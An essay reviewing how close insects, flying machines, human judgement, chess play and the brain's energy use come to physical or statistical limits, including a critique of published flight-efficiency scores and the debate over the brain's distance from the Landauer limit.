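Springs also affect which wingbeat takes the least power. The power needed to overcome drag grows with the cube of both the stroke's size and its frequency. The power needed to accelerate the wing grows with the cube of the frequency but only the square of the stroke's size. An animal with perfect springs has to supply only the power to overcome drag. Without springs it has to supply both, so it should favour large, slow strokes.

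Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Energy Storage Mechanism in Hovering Animal Flight*, used this difference to estimate how good various animals' springs are. For each animal they calculated two ideal wingbeats, one without springs and one with perfect springs, and adjusted the angle of the wing so that lift always matched weight. Hummingbirds, ladybirds and rhinoceros beetles were closer to the ideal without springs. Drone flies, hoverflies, honeybees and bumblebees were closer to the ideal with perfect springs, and hawkmoths fell in between.

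These matches are weaker evidence of optimality than they look, because Sheng and colleagues assume that animals minimise their energy use. They infer the quality of an animal's springs from which ideal its wingbeat resembles. If an animal falls between the two ideals, as the hawkmoth does, they conclude that it has moderate springs rather than that it flies inefficiently.

The fruit fly is a better test of the model. Its wings make up only about 0.24% of its weight, so accelerating them takes little energy, and even perfect springs would save at most 2% of the power. The two ideal wingbeats are therefore nearly the same, and the model would have failed if the fly's real wingbeat had been far from them, but it is close to both.

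Independent work offers some support for other species too. Sheng and colleagues cite an earlier calculation by Wu and Sun in which drone flies hovered with close to the minimum aerodynamic power. They also cite studies of hawkmoths in which the elastic thorax saved 25% to 60% of the power needed to accelerate the wings, which fits the moderate springs the model implies.

But being close to the minimum can be easy. A drone fly with perfect springs needs power within 5% of the least possible over a wide range of stroke sizes and frequencies. Similarly, many different amounts of pigment in a rod would have been nearly as good as the best amount.

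### When the cheapest flight is not the best

An insect that used as little energy as possible to fly might be unable to escape a predator. Gehrke and Mulleners measured this kind of trade-off with a robotic wing in a tank of water, scaled to imitate the wing of a large insect or a hummingbird. A computer program repeatedly varied how the wing tilted during each stroke and kept the motions that gave the most lift or the most lift per unit of power. The most efficient motion was 93% more efficient than the one with the greatest lift, but it produced 43% less lift. An animal that used a motion between the two would waste power only if it never needed the extra lift.

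Flies seem to have a large reserve of muscle power. In *Dipteran flight diversity is shaped by aerodynamic constraints, scaling, and evolutionary trade-offs*, Le Roy, Bharathi and colleagues (2026) filmed 46 species of flies with high-speed cameras and simulated the airflow around their wings. Assuming that muscle can deliver 100 watts per kilogram, they estimated that the available power was, on average, about twice what the flies needed to overcome drag while hovering.

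Carrying that reserve takes considerable power. Muscle makes up about 30% of a fruit fly's body mass. If the fly shed half of that muscle and kept the same wings, it would weigh 15% less, and by momentum theory the minimum power it needs to hover would fall by about 22%. But it would have little power left for accelerating, climbing or flying in wind.

Most of the species moved their wings in much the same way, with strokes of about 117° and some 240 beats a second. Le Roy and colleagues take this as evidence that aerodynamics tightly constrains wing motion, which is reasonable because the species differed much more in the shapes of their wings and bodies. But the similarity could have other causes, including shared ancestry, and it doesn't by itself show that the common wingbeat uses the least energy.

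Mosquitoes and midges are an exception. They beat their wings about 700 times a second in strokes of only 37°, need nearly three times as much power as other flies of their size, and have unusually large flight muscles. The likely reason is that males find females in swarms by the sound of their wings, and the fast, short strokes are loud. These insects may be well adapted, but they are clearly not minimising the energy they use to fly. The model that Sheng and colleagues used doesn't apply to such short strokes, so their comparison left out the group most likely to contradict its assumption.

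### Comparing animals with aircraft

AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop, has compared the efficiency of flying animals and aircraft. It multiplied the mass moved by the distance travelled and divided the result by the energy used, giving a score in kg·m/J.

*Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives the monarch an efficiency score of 0.065 to 0.36. *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (Fernandez, 2020) gives the albatross 1.4 to 3.0, and *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400* (Fernandez, 2020) gives the airliner 0.39 to 0.83. On these figures, the best animal was more efficient than the jet. A machine took the lead in October 2022, when *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (AI Impacts, 2022) gave a lightweight solar-powered drone a score of 111.7, at least 37 times the albatross's.

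The Zephyr's score is wrong, or at least not comparable with the others. AI Impacts calculated it as follows:

1. The drone carries 24 kilograms of batteries that store 435 watt-hours per kilogram, or about 38 million joules in total.
2. It flew 56,000 kilometres in 26 days.
3. Dividing the distance by the energy and multiplying by the drone's mass of 75 kilograms gives 111.7 kg·m/J.

This score counts only one battery charge for 26 days of flight. But the Zephyr recharges from the sun every day, and Airbus's *High-altitude flight powered by the sun* explains that the stored energy lets it fly through the night. If it emptied its batteries every night, it used 26 charges and its score falls to 4.3. That still excludes the sunlight that powered the motors directly during the day. If the drone used as much energy by day as by night, its score would be about 2.1, within the albatross's range.

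A simple check also shows that 111.7 can't be right. UBC's *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying* gives the energy needed to move a kilogram one metre through still air as *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, divided by the glide ratio. An aircraft with a glide ratio of 20 glides 20 metres forward for each metre of height it loses, and could score about 2 with a perfect motor. A score of 111.7 would require a glide ratio of about 1,100, and even the best sailplanes reach only about 70.

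AI Impacts may also have combined the distance of one flight with the duration of another. It dates the 26-day flight to August 2022 and the drone's first flight to 2018, but according to Mobility Engineering's *Airbus Zephyr S Breaks World Flight Endurance Record During Maiden Flight*, the first flight was the one that lasted just over 25 days.

The albatross's score has a similar problem. Fernandez divides the bird's speed over the ground by the energy it gets from food, but an albatross takes much of its energy from the wind. *New research unlocks clues about the iconic flight of the wandering albatross* (2022) describes how it climbs into the wind and descends with the wind behind it. If its muscles turned 20% of its food energy into work, it would need a glide ratio of roughly 70 to 150 to match its score in still air. No bird comes near that, so the wind must have supplied most of the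 energy.

The monarch's score depends heavily on how much it soars. The high estimate assumes it soars 85% of the time, and the low estimate assumes 50%. The estimates also rely on a figure for the energy used in flapping that comes from a different species of butterfly.

The table adds the bumblebees and barn swallows, with scores calculated from their measured metabolic power in forward flight.

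| Flyer | Distance per kilojoule | Mass × distance per joule (kg·m/J) | Energy not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumblebee | 37,000 m | 0.007 | none |
| Barn swallow | 6,500 m | 0.12 | none |
| Monarch butterfly | 100,000–600,000 m | 0.065–0.36 | rising air |
| Wandering albatross | 240 m | 1.4–3.0 | wind |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 m | 0.39–0.83 | none |
| Zephyr S, as published | 1,490 m | 111.7 | nearly all the sunlight |

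Which flyer ranks first depends on the measure. The monarch flies farthest per kilojoule, at least 67 times the published figure for the Zephyr, mainly because it weighs so little. Multiplying distance per kilojoule by mass favours large flyers and puts the Zephyr first. Among flyers that supply all their own energy, the 747 scores highest on this second measure, with at least 50 times the bumblebee's score. The jet's score includes the mass of the whole aircraft, however, and would be much lower if only passengers and cargo counted. A hovering bee scores zero however efficient it is, because it covers no distance.

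None of these scores shows how close a flyer is to a physical limit. The 747 scores better than the bumblebee partly because it is large and fast, and large flyers lose proportionally less energy to drag. It is more useful to compare a flyer's wingbeat with the one that would use the least energy for the same body. Some insects do well on this measure because of how they move their wings, within a body plan that fixes wing size and muscle type. The muscle could be improved much more. With a weightless motor that turned half of its food energy into wing motion, a bumblebee could hover with the same wingbeat on less than a fifth of the food.

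## Human performance compared with the best possible answer

Momentum theory gives the minimum power needed to hover, which is a standard for judging a bee's flight. Some mental tasks have a similar standard because logic or statistics determines the best possible answer. These tasks can test the premise that human cognition shows no sign of having reached a limit. The premise looks doubtful for some brief judgements, in which people use half or more of the available information. It holds up much better for chess and mathematics.

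### Symmetry in random dots

Horace Barlow, who explained the eye's dark noise, also tested perception on tasks more complex than detecting a flash of light. In one task, people looked at patterns of random dots and judged whether the two halves tended to mirror each other. Random patterns contain some matches by chance, so even an ideal observer makes mistakes when the symmetry is weak.

Suppose an observer can compare 100 places on one side of the axis with their mirror positions on the other. In a random pattern, each pair matches half the time, which gives 50 matches on average with a standard deviation of 5. In a weakly symmetric pattern, each pair matches 60% of the time, which gives 60 matches on average. An ideal observer who counts every match has a d′ of 2 and is right 84% of the time. An observer who uses only half the pairs has a d′ of 1.4 and is right 76% of the time. This observer's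 efficiency, the square of the ratio of the two d′ values, is 50%.

That is also the best efficiency people reached in the real task, according to *The absolute efficiency of perceptual decisions* (1980). Bialek describes the result as within a factor of two of the statistical limit. This is impressive because no single dot reveals the symmetry, so the brain has to compare distant parts of the pattern.

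People can also come close to the limit when they judge motion in films of random dots. But Bialek notes that they seem to ignore the dots' fine positions and can't combine information efficiently over many frames.

### Predictions about everyday quantities

If a film has taken $40 million so far, how much will it take in total? Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, compared people's answers to such questions with the best possible guess, which they calculated as follows:

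1. Before the clue, the total T has some probability distribution, p(T), called the prior. For films, it describes how much films take in general.
2. The clue is the amount *t* reached so far. If every point along the way is equally likely, the chance of any particular *t* up to T is proportional to 1/T.
3. Multiplying the two gives the probability of each total after the clue, which is proportional to p(T)/T for totals of at least *t*.
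4. The best guess is the median of this distribution, the value that the true total is equally likely to exceed or fall short of.

The best rule for predicting a total depends on the shape of the prior. Film takings roughly follow a power law, in which p(T) is proportional to T^(−γ), and the best guess is 2^(1/γ) × *t*, where *t* is the amount taken so far. For real films the multiplier is about 1.5, so a film that has taken $40 million should finish at about $60 million. The same rule would be absurd for life spans, because it would predict that a 10-year-old girl will die at 15. Life spans follow a bell curve around 75 years, so the best guess for a young man is about 75, and for a very old man it is slightly more than his present age.

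Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 350 undergraduates to answer such questions by intuition. They dropped the question about marriages because 52% of students predicted that the marriage would last forever. For five of the eight remaining quantities, the students' median answers were indistinguishable from the best possible guesses: life spans, film running times, film takings, the lengths of poems and the terms of members of the US House of Representatives. Answers about cake baking times were also close.

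The students were less accurate at predicting the reigns of pharaohs. The best guess adds about 6.5 years to the reign so far, but the students added more. When the experimenters asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, the median answer was 30 years, which is too long. An ideal reasoner with that belief would add about 12 years, which matched the students' predictions well. The students seem to have used the right rule with a mistaken belief about how long pharaohs reigned.

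These results are good evidence that people know roughly how everyday quantities are distributed, but weak evidence of how well any one person reasons. Each median combines the guesses of about 25 to 40 people. If a third of them guessed $45 million for the film, a third $60 million and a third $90 million, the median would be perfect even though most of the guesses were poor. People are also not accurate about everything familiar. The Psychonomic Society's *You may know more about Egyptian Pharaohs than about your local bus* describes later work in which people who knew a public transport system tended to underestimate its quantities, while people who didn't know it overestimated them.

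### Adding up clicks

Brunton, Botvinick and Brody (2013), in *Rats and Humans Can Optimally Accumulate Evidence for Decision-Making*, tested individuals by playing two streams of randomly timed clicks, one from the left and one from the right. Nineteen rats and three people had to choose the side with more clicks, and four people did a version with flashing bars.

Errors could arise because the running total drifts in memory or because each new click adds noise. Memory noise grows with the length of the trial, while click noise grows with the number of clicks. The experimenters varied both trial length and number of clicks, so a model could separate the two sources of noise. In all seven human data sets and for 13 of the 19 rats, the best estimate of memory noise was zero, so the errors came from taking in new clicks.

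"Optimally" in the title therefore describes how subjects kept the total, and their overall performance was not perfect. In the human listening task, each click added noise with a variance of about 0.5 squared clicks. After 24 clicks on the right and 16 on the left, the error in the total would have a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.5), or about 4.5 clicks. The listener would choose correctly about 96% of the time, compared with 100% for a perfect counter. For rats, with a variance of 1.9 per click, the figure would be about 82%. (These calculations leave out lapses of attention and the weaker response to clicks that follow closely on others.)

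The memory may not have been perfect either. The model allowed the total to leak away or grow by itself, and the rate of this change in people, ignoring its direction, averaged 0.23 per second. If the total leaked at that rate, a click at the start of a four-second trial would count only 40% as much as one at the end. Estimation errors probably account for some of the 0.23, because an average that ignores direction would come out above zero even if every true rate were zero.

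### Noise in the reasoning itself

Brunton and colleagues could not tell whether the noise arose in hearing a click or in adding it to the total. *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) used a task that could separate noise in perceiving each item from noise in combining them. People saw 2 to 16 tilted patterns in quick succession, like cards from a deck, and judged which of two or three decks they came from. Each deck had a different most common tilt, but the decks overlapped so much that a single card gave only weak evidence.

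Errors from different sources change differently with the task. Noise in choosing the final answer should not increase with the number of cards, and noise in vision should be the same with two decks or three, but neither prediction fitted the data. Poor vision alone could explain the errors only if people confused tilts about 20 degrees apart, and a direct test showed that they could distinguish tilts 2.4 degrees apart. In the best model, inference (interpreting each card or adding it to the total) accounted for 89% of the excess variability in one experiment and 96% in another.

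To separate consistent biases in inference from random errors, Drugowitsch and colleagues ran a third experiment in which they secretly showed each sequence twice. A person with a fixed bias would give the same wrong answer both times, while random noise would often lead to different answers. About a third of the shortfall came from consistent biases, such as giving too much weight to recent cards, and the other two thirds was random. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) had argued in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* that flawed inference is a major source of variable behaviour that researchers mistake for noise. The results from the repeated sequences suggest that flawed rules matter, but that noise within the inference matters more, at least in this task.

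The random part alone lost about 30% of the information in each card. The cards always appeared at about three per second, so this experiment couldn't separate noise in memory from noise in adding a card. Brunton's result makes noise in adding a card the more likely source, though the tasks differ.

*The brain's imperfect execution of mathematically optimal perception*, published by Neuroscience News, describes a visual-search experiment in which people's d′ fell 18.1% short of the optimum. Squaring the remaining 81.9% gives an efficiency of 67%. Barlow's 50% has been cited as an example of near-optimal perception, while 67% and a loss of 30% have been cited as examples of suboptimal performance. The measures are not identical, but the disagreement is partly about what to call similar numbers. All three results suggest that people use much of the information in simple tasks but also lose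 a substantial share.

### How beliefs and costs can make an answer look optimal

To calculate the best answer, a researcher must specify how likely each possibility was beforehand and how bad each kind of error is. If the researcher changes either, an answer that counted as a mistake can become the best one.

Suppose the evidence alone gives a 40% chance that a dot pattern is symmetric, and a person answers "symmetric". If symmetric and random patterns are equally common and both errors are equally bad, this is a mistake. But if the person believes that symmetric patterns are twice as common, the chance of symmetry rises to 57% and "symmetric" is the better answer. It is also the better answer at 40% if the person considers missing a symmetric pattern twice as bad as reporting one that isn't there. The expected loss is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for answering "random" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for answering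 "symmetric".

A researcher who can choose which beliefs or values to attribute to people after seeing their answers can justify almost any consistent threshold. *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) reviews many departures from optimal behaviour and the explanations researchers have offered for them. People who have a fixed time to earn as many points as possible usually respond too slowly, perhaps because they value accuracy for its own sake. Doctors and airport screeners searching for rare targets answer too quickly and miss too many, perhaps because they value speed. Either explanation could be true, but unless researchers measure these values separately, they could use the two explanations to excuse responses that are too slow or too fast.

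*Optimal inference with suboptimal models* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) defines optimal inference relative to a person's own beliefs, so even addiction can count as optimal inference from a poor model of the world. This definition may help psychiatrists find the belief that drives a behaviour. It can't be used to judge whether human intelligence is near a limit, because having a good model of the world is a large part of being intelligent. In the question about pharaohs, for example, the students' reasoning may have been optimal given what they believed, but a better-informed person would have given better answers.

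The test is fairer when people's beliefs are measured separately, as when Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked other students about a typical reign. They had no such measurement for time spent on hold to a box office, and nobody knew the true distribution of waiting times, so they worked out which prior best fitted the answers. This method can show what people expect, but it assumes that they reason optimally, so it can't test whether they do.

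A benchmark can also make people look worse than they are. When the right answer changes over time, an observer should gradually discount old evidence. *Rats adopt the optimal timescale for evidence integration in a dynamic environment* (Piet, El Hady and Brody, 2018) shows that the best discounting rate depends on noise in the observer's senses as well as on how quickly the world changes. By that standard the rats did well. A researcher who ignored sensory noise could have given them a lower score, even though their rate was right for the noise in their hearing.

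Some of the departures from the best possible performance that Rahnev and Denison report are common but reduce accuracy only slightly. They reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged the tilt of a pattern in four sessions of 480 trials each. In 57 of the 68 sessions, people favoured one answer more than chance would explain. An observer with a d′ of 2 who misplaced the threshold by 0.3 standard deviations would give one answer 57% of the time. This bias would be easy to detect in 480 trials, but it would lower accuracy only from 84% to 83%.

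Other failures are more serious, and people can sometimes overcome them. Searchers who missed rare targets did better after a block of practice with common targets and feedback, so their eyes and brains were evidently capable of better performance than they had shown before.

### Chess endings with known values

In chess, nobody has to guess at a player's beliefs to identify a mistake, provided that few enough pieces remain. Every position has a definite value: with perfect play by both sides, White wins, Black wins or the game is a draw. A tablebase is a computer file that lists this value for every position with up to a certain number of pieces. A program builds one by working backwards:

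1. It lists every possible position and marks those that end the game. A player in checkmate has lost. A player who has no legal move but is not in check has a draw, called stalemate.
2. It marks a position as won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
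4. It repeats the second and third steps until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used a chess tablebase for positions with up to six pieces, including kings and pawns. Seven-piece tablebases already existed but took up more than 100 terabytes. The researchers searched about 200 million amateur games from an internet server and about a million tournament games by the world's best players. They found 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 elite ones, excluding positions that were already lost. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the position's value for the player who made it.

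In one example with three pieces, White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e6, Black has only a king on e8, and it is White's turn. (The letter gives the column and the number gives the row.) White can push the pawn to e7, and Black's only legal move is then to move the king to f7. White's king goes to d7, where it guards e8, and on the next move the pawn reaches e8 and becomes a queen. A king and queen can always beat a lone king from there, so the position's value is a win for White.

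White has five other legal moves, all with the king, and each turns a certain win into a draw. If the king steps back to d5, for example, Black's king goes to e7 and blocks the pawn. White can drive it back, but with correct play by Black the game ends in stalemate or White loses the pawn. Such positions are hard for beginners because the blunder changes so little on the board.

Anderson and colleagues measure the danger of a position by its "blunder potential", the share of legal moves that are blunders. Here it is five sixths, or 83%, which is also how often a player who moved at random would go wrong. Real players do much better. If a player is *c* times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, then in a position with *n* legal moves and *b* blunders,

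chance of a blunder = *b* / (*c*(*n* − *b*) + *b*).

The best fit was a *c* of about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the elite players. In the example, that gives a 25% chance of a blunder for amateurs and a 5% chance for elite players. An experienced player who knows this textbook ending would do far better, because the formula describes an average over many positions. It gives these rates at other levels of danger:

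| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateur blunder rate | Elite blunder rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 13% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 38% | 8.3% |

The comparison exaggerates the effect of skill because many of the amateurs had only three minutes for all their moves in a game. But within each group, stronger players also blundered less. Players receive an Elo rating based on their results, and most amateurs are rated between 1,000 and 2,000. The blunder rate fell smoothly as ratings rose and then began to level off.

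The difficulty of the position affected errors more than the player's skill did. Among amateurs, raising the blunder potential by 20 percentage points added more errors than a drop of 600 rating points, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 97%. Players rated 2,700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often in the most dangerous positions than players rated 1,200 did in fairly safe ones. In a few common positions, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones, and nobody has explained why.

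These endings are direct evidence that chess skill can exceed the human level. The best human players still blunder in positions with six pieces or fewer, which textbooks cover at length, whereas a perfect player never would.

A full chess game is harder to judge, because no tablebase covers it. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, point out that even the best chess programs can't determine the optimal move in most positions. They compared over 100,000 professional moves with the choices of a very strong program and a weaker one that played at about human level. Professionals differed from the weaker program more often in complex positions, but their moves were not systematically worse. They also differed from it more often when they moved faster, and these faster moves tended to be better, which suggests that experience often lets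 them see a good move without much calculation.

### Machines above human level

The best human chess players are at least as far from perfect play as they are from the best machines. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, notes that chess programs overtook the strongest human players nearly three decades ago. Only a handful of people at any time are rated above 2,800, while the strongest programs are rated above 3,500 on computer rating lists. A player rated 700 points higher than an opponent should score about 98 points in 100 games, with a draw counting as half a point. The two scales don't match exactly, because the programs earn their ratings mostly by playing each other.

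AI systems have also gone beyond what human mathematicians had achieved on some famous problems. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles a question mathematicians had been trying to answer for decades. The question was whether a certain kind of transformation of infinite-dimensional space (a bounded linear operator on a separable complex Hilbert space) must always map some closed subspace into itself, apart from the trivial cases. The paper constructs a counterexample, so the answer is no. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

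In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes a new algorithm by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm always finishes in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. A method from 1995 achieves this on average by making random choices, but for decades no one knew whether any method could guarantee it without them. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas, and that they verified, simplified and clarified them. In general, any correct method has to look at every link at least once, because a link it skipped might have the lowest weight. The new algorithm is therefore within a constant factor of the fastest possible, but no such limit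 is known for the skill of finding algorithms.

These results prove that human performance was not the maximum possible, but not that a brain running on 20 watts could have done better. The machines differ from brains in materials, speed and the amount of data they learn from, and training them takes far more power than a brain uses. In the terms used for the eye, the results show that people are below the device limit, without showing where the materials limit for living tissue is.

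Energy is not the whole explanation, because a phone that draws a few watts can run a chess program strong enough to beat any human player. Twenty watts is plenty for superhuman chess in silicon, but we can't conclude that neurons could do the same. A human brain also has to see, walk and talk, and it didn't evolve to play chess.

### Short judgements and long searches

People come closest to the best possible answer in short, repeated judgements that depend on one or two quantities, such as which side produced more clicks. They do worse when there are more possibilities to track. In four experiments, Yeon and Rahnev (2020), *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, found that most of the sensory information was lost before it reached the decision. In the card task, people's choices were also further from the best possible ones with three decks than with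 two. People fall furthest short in long searches, such as a chess game or the hunt for a proof, where each step leads to several possible next steps. With six options at each step, ten steps give about 60 million possible paths.

Part of the reason is that small errors accumulate. Suppose that winning an endgame takes 20 correct moves in a row, and that half of the legal moves each time are blunders. An elite player who errs 1% of the time will get through all 20 without a mistake 82% of the time. An amateur who errs 6.3% of the time will manage it only 27% of the time. A player can therefore be close to perfect on each move and still fall well short over a whole game. (Opponents also make mistakes, so a single blunder doesn't always cost the win.)

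Researchers' methods also contribute to the pattern, because they can calculate an ideal observer only for fairly simple tasks, and most of the evidence for near-optimal performance therefore comes from those. Tablebases set a stricter standard than the experiments with clicks and dots, since perfect chess may require far more computation than a brain can do in the time available. People might therefore be as close to their own limits in chess as in judging symmetry.

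The chess data don't show that the length of a search causes errors, either. Anderson and colleagues predicted blunders with 73% accuracy from the numbers of sound and bad moves immediately available, in a sample where guessing would be right half the time. Adding the opponent's possible replies raised accuracy only to 75%. The replies were more useful among positions with the same numbers of moves and blunders, where they gave 70% accuracy by themselves, but looking further ahead did not improve the predictions. A better test would keep the share of bad moves constant and vary how many moves ahead a player must see to find the right one.

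## Energy and information audits of the brain

Comparing people's answers with perfect ones does not show whether neurons are close to a physical limit, because a chess player who blunders may still have a brain whose parts waste almost nothing. Several researchers have instead compared the energy the brain uses with the minimum that physics allows. Their answers range from about 1.3 times the minimum to a hundred million times, mostly because they disagree about what to count as a computation.

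### The least energy that erasing a bit requires

The usual minimum is the Landauer limit, kT ln 2 for each erased bit. A very simple memory shows where it comes from:

1. A box holds one gas molecule. The molecule is in the left half for a 0 and in the right half for a 1, and a partition keeps it there.
2. Erasing the bit means resetting it to 0 whatever it was before. One way is to remove the partition and slide a piston in from the right until the molecule has only the left half to move in.
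3. The molecule pushes back with an average pressure of kT/V, where V is the volume open to it. Halving the volume against this pressure takes an amount of work equal to kT ln 2.
4. The temperature stays constant, so the molecule has no more energy at the end than at the start. All the work leaves the box as heat.

Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one. Whatever the method, the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses.

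At body temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which would pay for

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹

erasures a second. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was studying how much computing power would match a brain, considered a similar figure as an upper bound. Jared Kaplan, a physicist it consulted, thought that the brain's real amount of computation was almost certainly many orders of magnitude lower.

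The limit applies only to erasing bits. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, and *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* gives the example of a full hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. A computer could avoid most erasures by keeping its intermediate results and later running the steps backwards. Such "reversible" computers are still far from practical use.

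### Computation and communication in the cortex

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). William Levy and Victoria Calvert asked how much of that energy goes to computation in their 2021 audit, *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. They classed receiving and combining inputs as computation. Communication included sending pulses along axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, and releasing the chemicals that pass a signal to the next cell. *Brain power*, a commentary on the audit, notes that it sorts energy by its role in information processing rather than by type of cellular activity.

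Levy and Calvert put computation in the cortex at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts, figures that *Dialog between artificial intelligence & natural intelligence* also cites. The rest of the brain's 20 watts goes to other parts of the brain, to keeping cells alive, and to heat that cells lose when they turn glucose into usable energy.

Computer chips, like brains, use a lot of energy on communication. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that adding two numbers on a chip takes about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching them from memory takes about 64,000 times as much.

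Even the small share of the brain's energy that goes to computation is far above the physical minimum. Levy and Calvert found that neurons compute about 10⁸ times less efficiently than physics allows. If the Landauer limit is the standard, a neuron uses roughly 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules per bit.

Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) attributed 99.998% of the energy use to communication and 0.002% to computation, and predicted that one aspect of computation takes place near the physical limit. In the 2021 audit, computation's share was almost 3%. Levy worked on both, so the difference is unlikely to come from opposing theoretical views. It shows how much the results of such audits depend on what researchers choose to count.

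### Why neurons might stop far above the limit

Levy and Calvert argue that, despite the gap of 10⁸, evolution has given neurons the most bits per joule that their energy needs allow, and that this determines how many inputs a neuron should combine before it fires.

A toy version shows how the argument works. A neuron estimates some quantity by averaging N noisy inputs. The error falls as 1/√N, so the information it gains is about ½ log₂ N bits. Let each input cost 1 unit of energy, and let sending the answer cost 100 units however many inputs there are. The neuron then gets

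½ log₂ N / (100 + N)

bits per unit of energy. With 10 inputs that is 1.5 bits per 100 units, with 38 it reaches its maximum of 1.9, and with 1,000 it falls to 0.45. If sending the answer cost nothing, three inputs would be best. Expensive communication therefore makes it worthwhile to gather many inputs for each pulse.

Levy and Calvert's own function is more elaborate than the toy version. They made two predictions of the number of synaptic transmissions needed to fire a neuron, 2,500 and 2,000. The agreement is encouraging, but in problems of this kind a wide range of values tends to do almost as well as the optimum. In the toy version, any number of inputs from about 21 to 69 comes within 5% of the best result, so a neuron could be nearly as efficient as possible without much fine-tuning.

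Experiments on single synapses give more direct support. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes earlier work on the synapse that relays signals from the retina to the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain. Larger currents at this synapse would transmit more information, but currents larger or smaller than the natural ones would transmit less information per unit of energy. The synapse seems to be tuned for energy efficiency, and it would perform better if the animal could use more energy on it.

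### Audits that find almost no waste

Some researchers put the brain much closer to the Landauer limit. In *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo calculate a limit of 2.37 watts for the human brain and compare it with about 3 watts of actual use, which gives an efficiency of 79%. Wang (2026) explains in *How does the brain do more with less energy?* that their model groups neurons into spheres arranged to use as little energy as possible.

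Ma and Guo assume that each new set of inputs makes a sphere produce a new stretch of electrical waveform, which erases all the information in the old one. Their 2.37 watts would be enough to erase about 8 × 10²⁰ bits a second, or ten billion a second for each of the brain's 80 billion or so neurons. Cannell estimates that an average axon carries about 10 bits a second. A detailed record of a neuron's voltage may contain billions of bits, but other neurons receive very little of that detail, so it is hard to see why erasing it should count as useful work. Ma and Guo call their limit a rough reference.

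*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) arrives at the limit by counting even smaller events, the movements of individual protons, as logical operations. A neuron's electrical pulses depend on membrane channels that open when the voltage changes, and these protons move within the parts of the channels that sense voltage. Counting their movements gives more than 1.2 × 10²¹ operations a second in the cortex. But many channels have to open to produce one pulse. Counting each proton separately is like counting every electron in a transistor as a calculation, and it could make almost any device look efficient.

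### Yudkowsky, Cannell and spxtr

The best-known dispute about these numbers took place mostly on internet forums in 2023. It began with a passage from Yudkowsky, quoted in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, which says the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. Cannell rounds this to six orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky reasons that a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of axon before it can send another pulse. This pumping is irreversible. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a discussion that invited experts to test Cannell's claims, one commenter added that about 10,000 molecules carry each pulse across a synapse.

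Some physicists agree that axons are wasteful. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expects the machinery that moves one bit along an axon to be very far from the theoretical limit, and contrasts it with protein synthesis, which is very efficient. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) attributes part of the inefficiency to the redundancy a nerve needs to work at all, since it is a large system with many moving parts.

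Cannell replies in *Brain Efficiency* that the Landauer limit is the wrong minimum for a working brain's energy use, citing reliability, synapses and wiring.

**Reliability.** Heat can flip a stored bit, but a flip is less likely when more energy holds the bit in place. Cannell calculates that a bit held with about the Landauer limit of energy is wrong 49% of the time, which makes it useless. Reliable bits in a fast computer need about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), which is 54 times the Landauer limit.

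*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objects that a device needn't lose that energy, because in principle it can recover everything above kT ln 2 when it erases the bit. Cannell replies that brains and all ordinary computers do lose it, which is compatible with the objection.

**Synapses.** Cannell argues that a synapse stores a connection strength, multiplies the incoming signal by it, and adjusts it as the brain learns, which is much more than passing on one bit. If a synapse does this by letting charged particles through, the number of particles varies by about the square root of that number, as photon counts do. Telling 256 levels apart (8 bits of precision) therefore takes about 256², or 65,000 particles. Cannell's own estimate is about 100,000, at roughly 0.1 electronvolts each.

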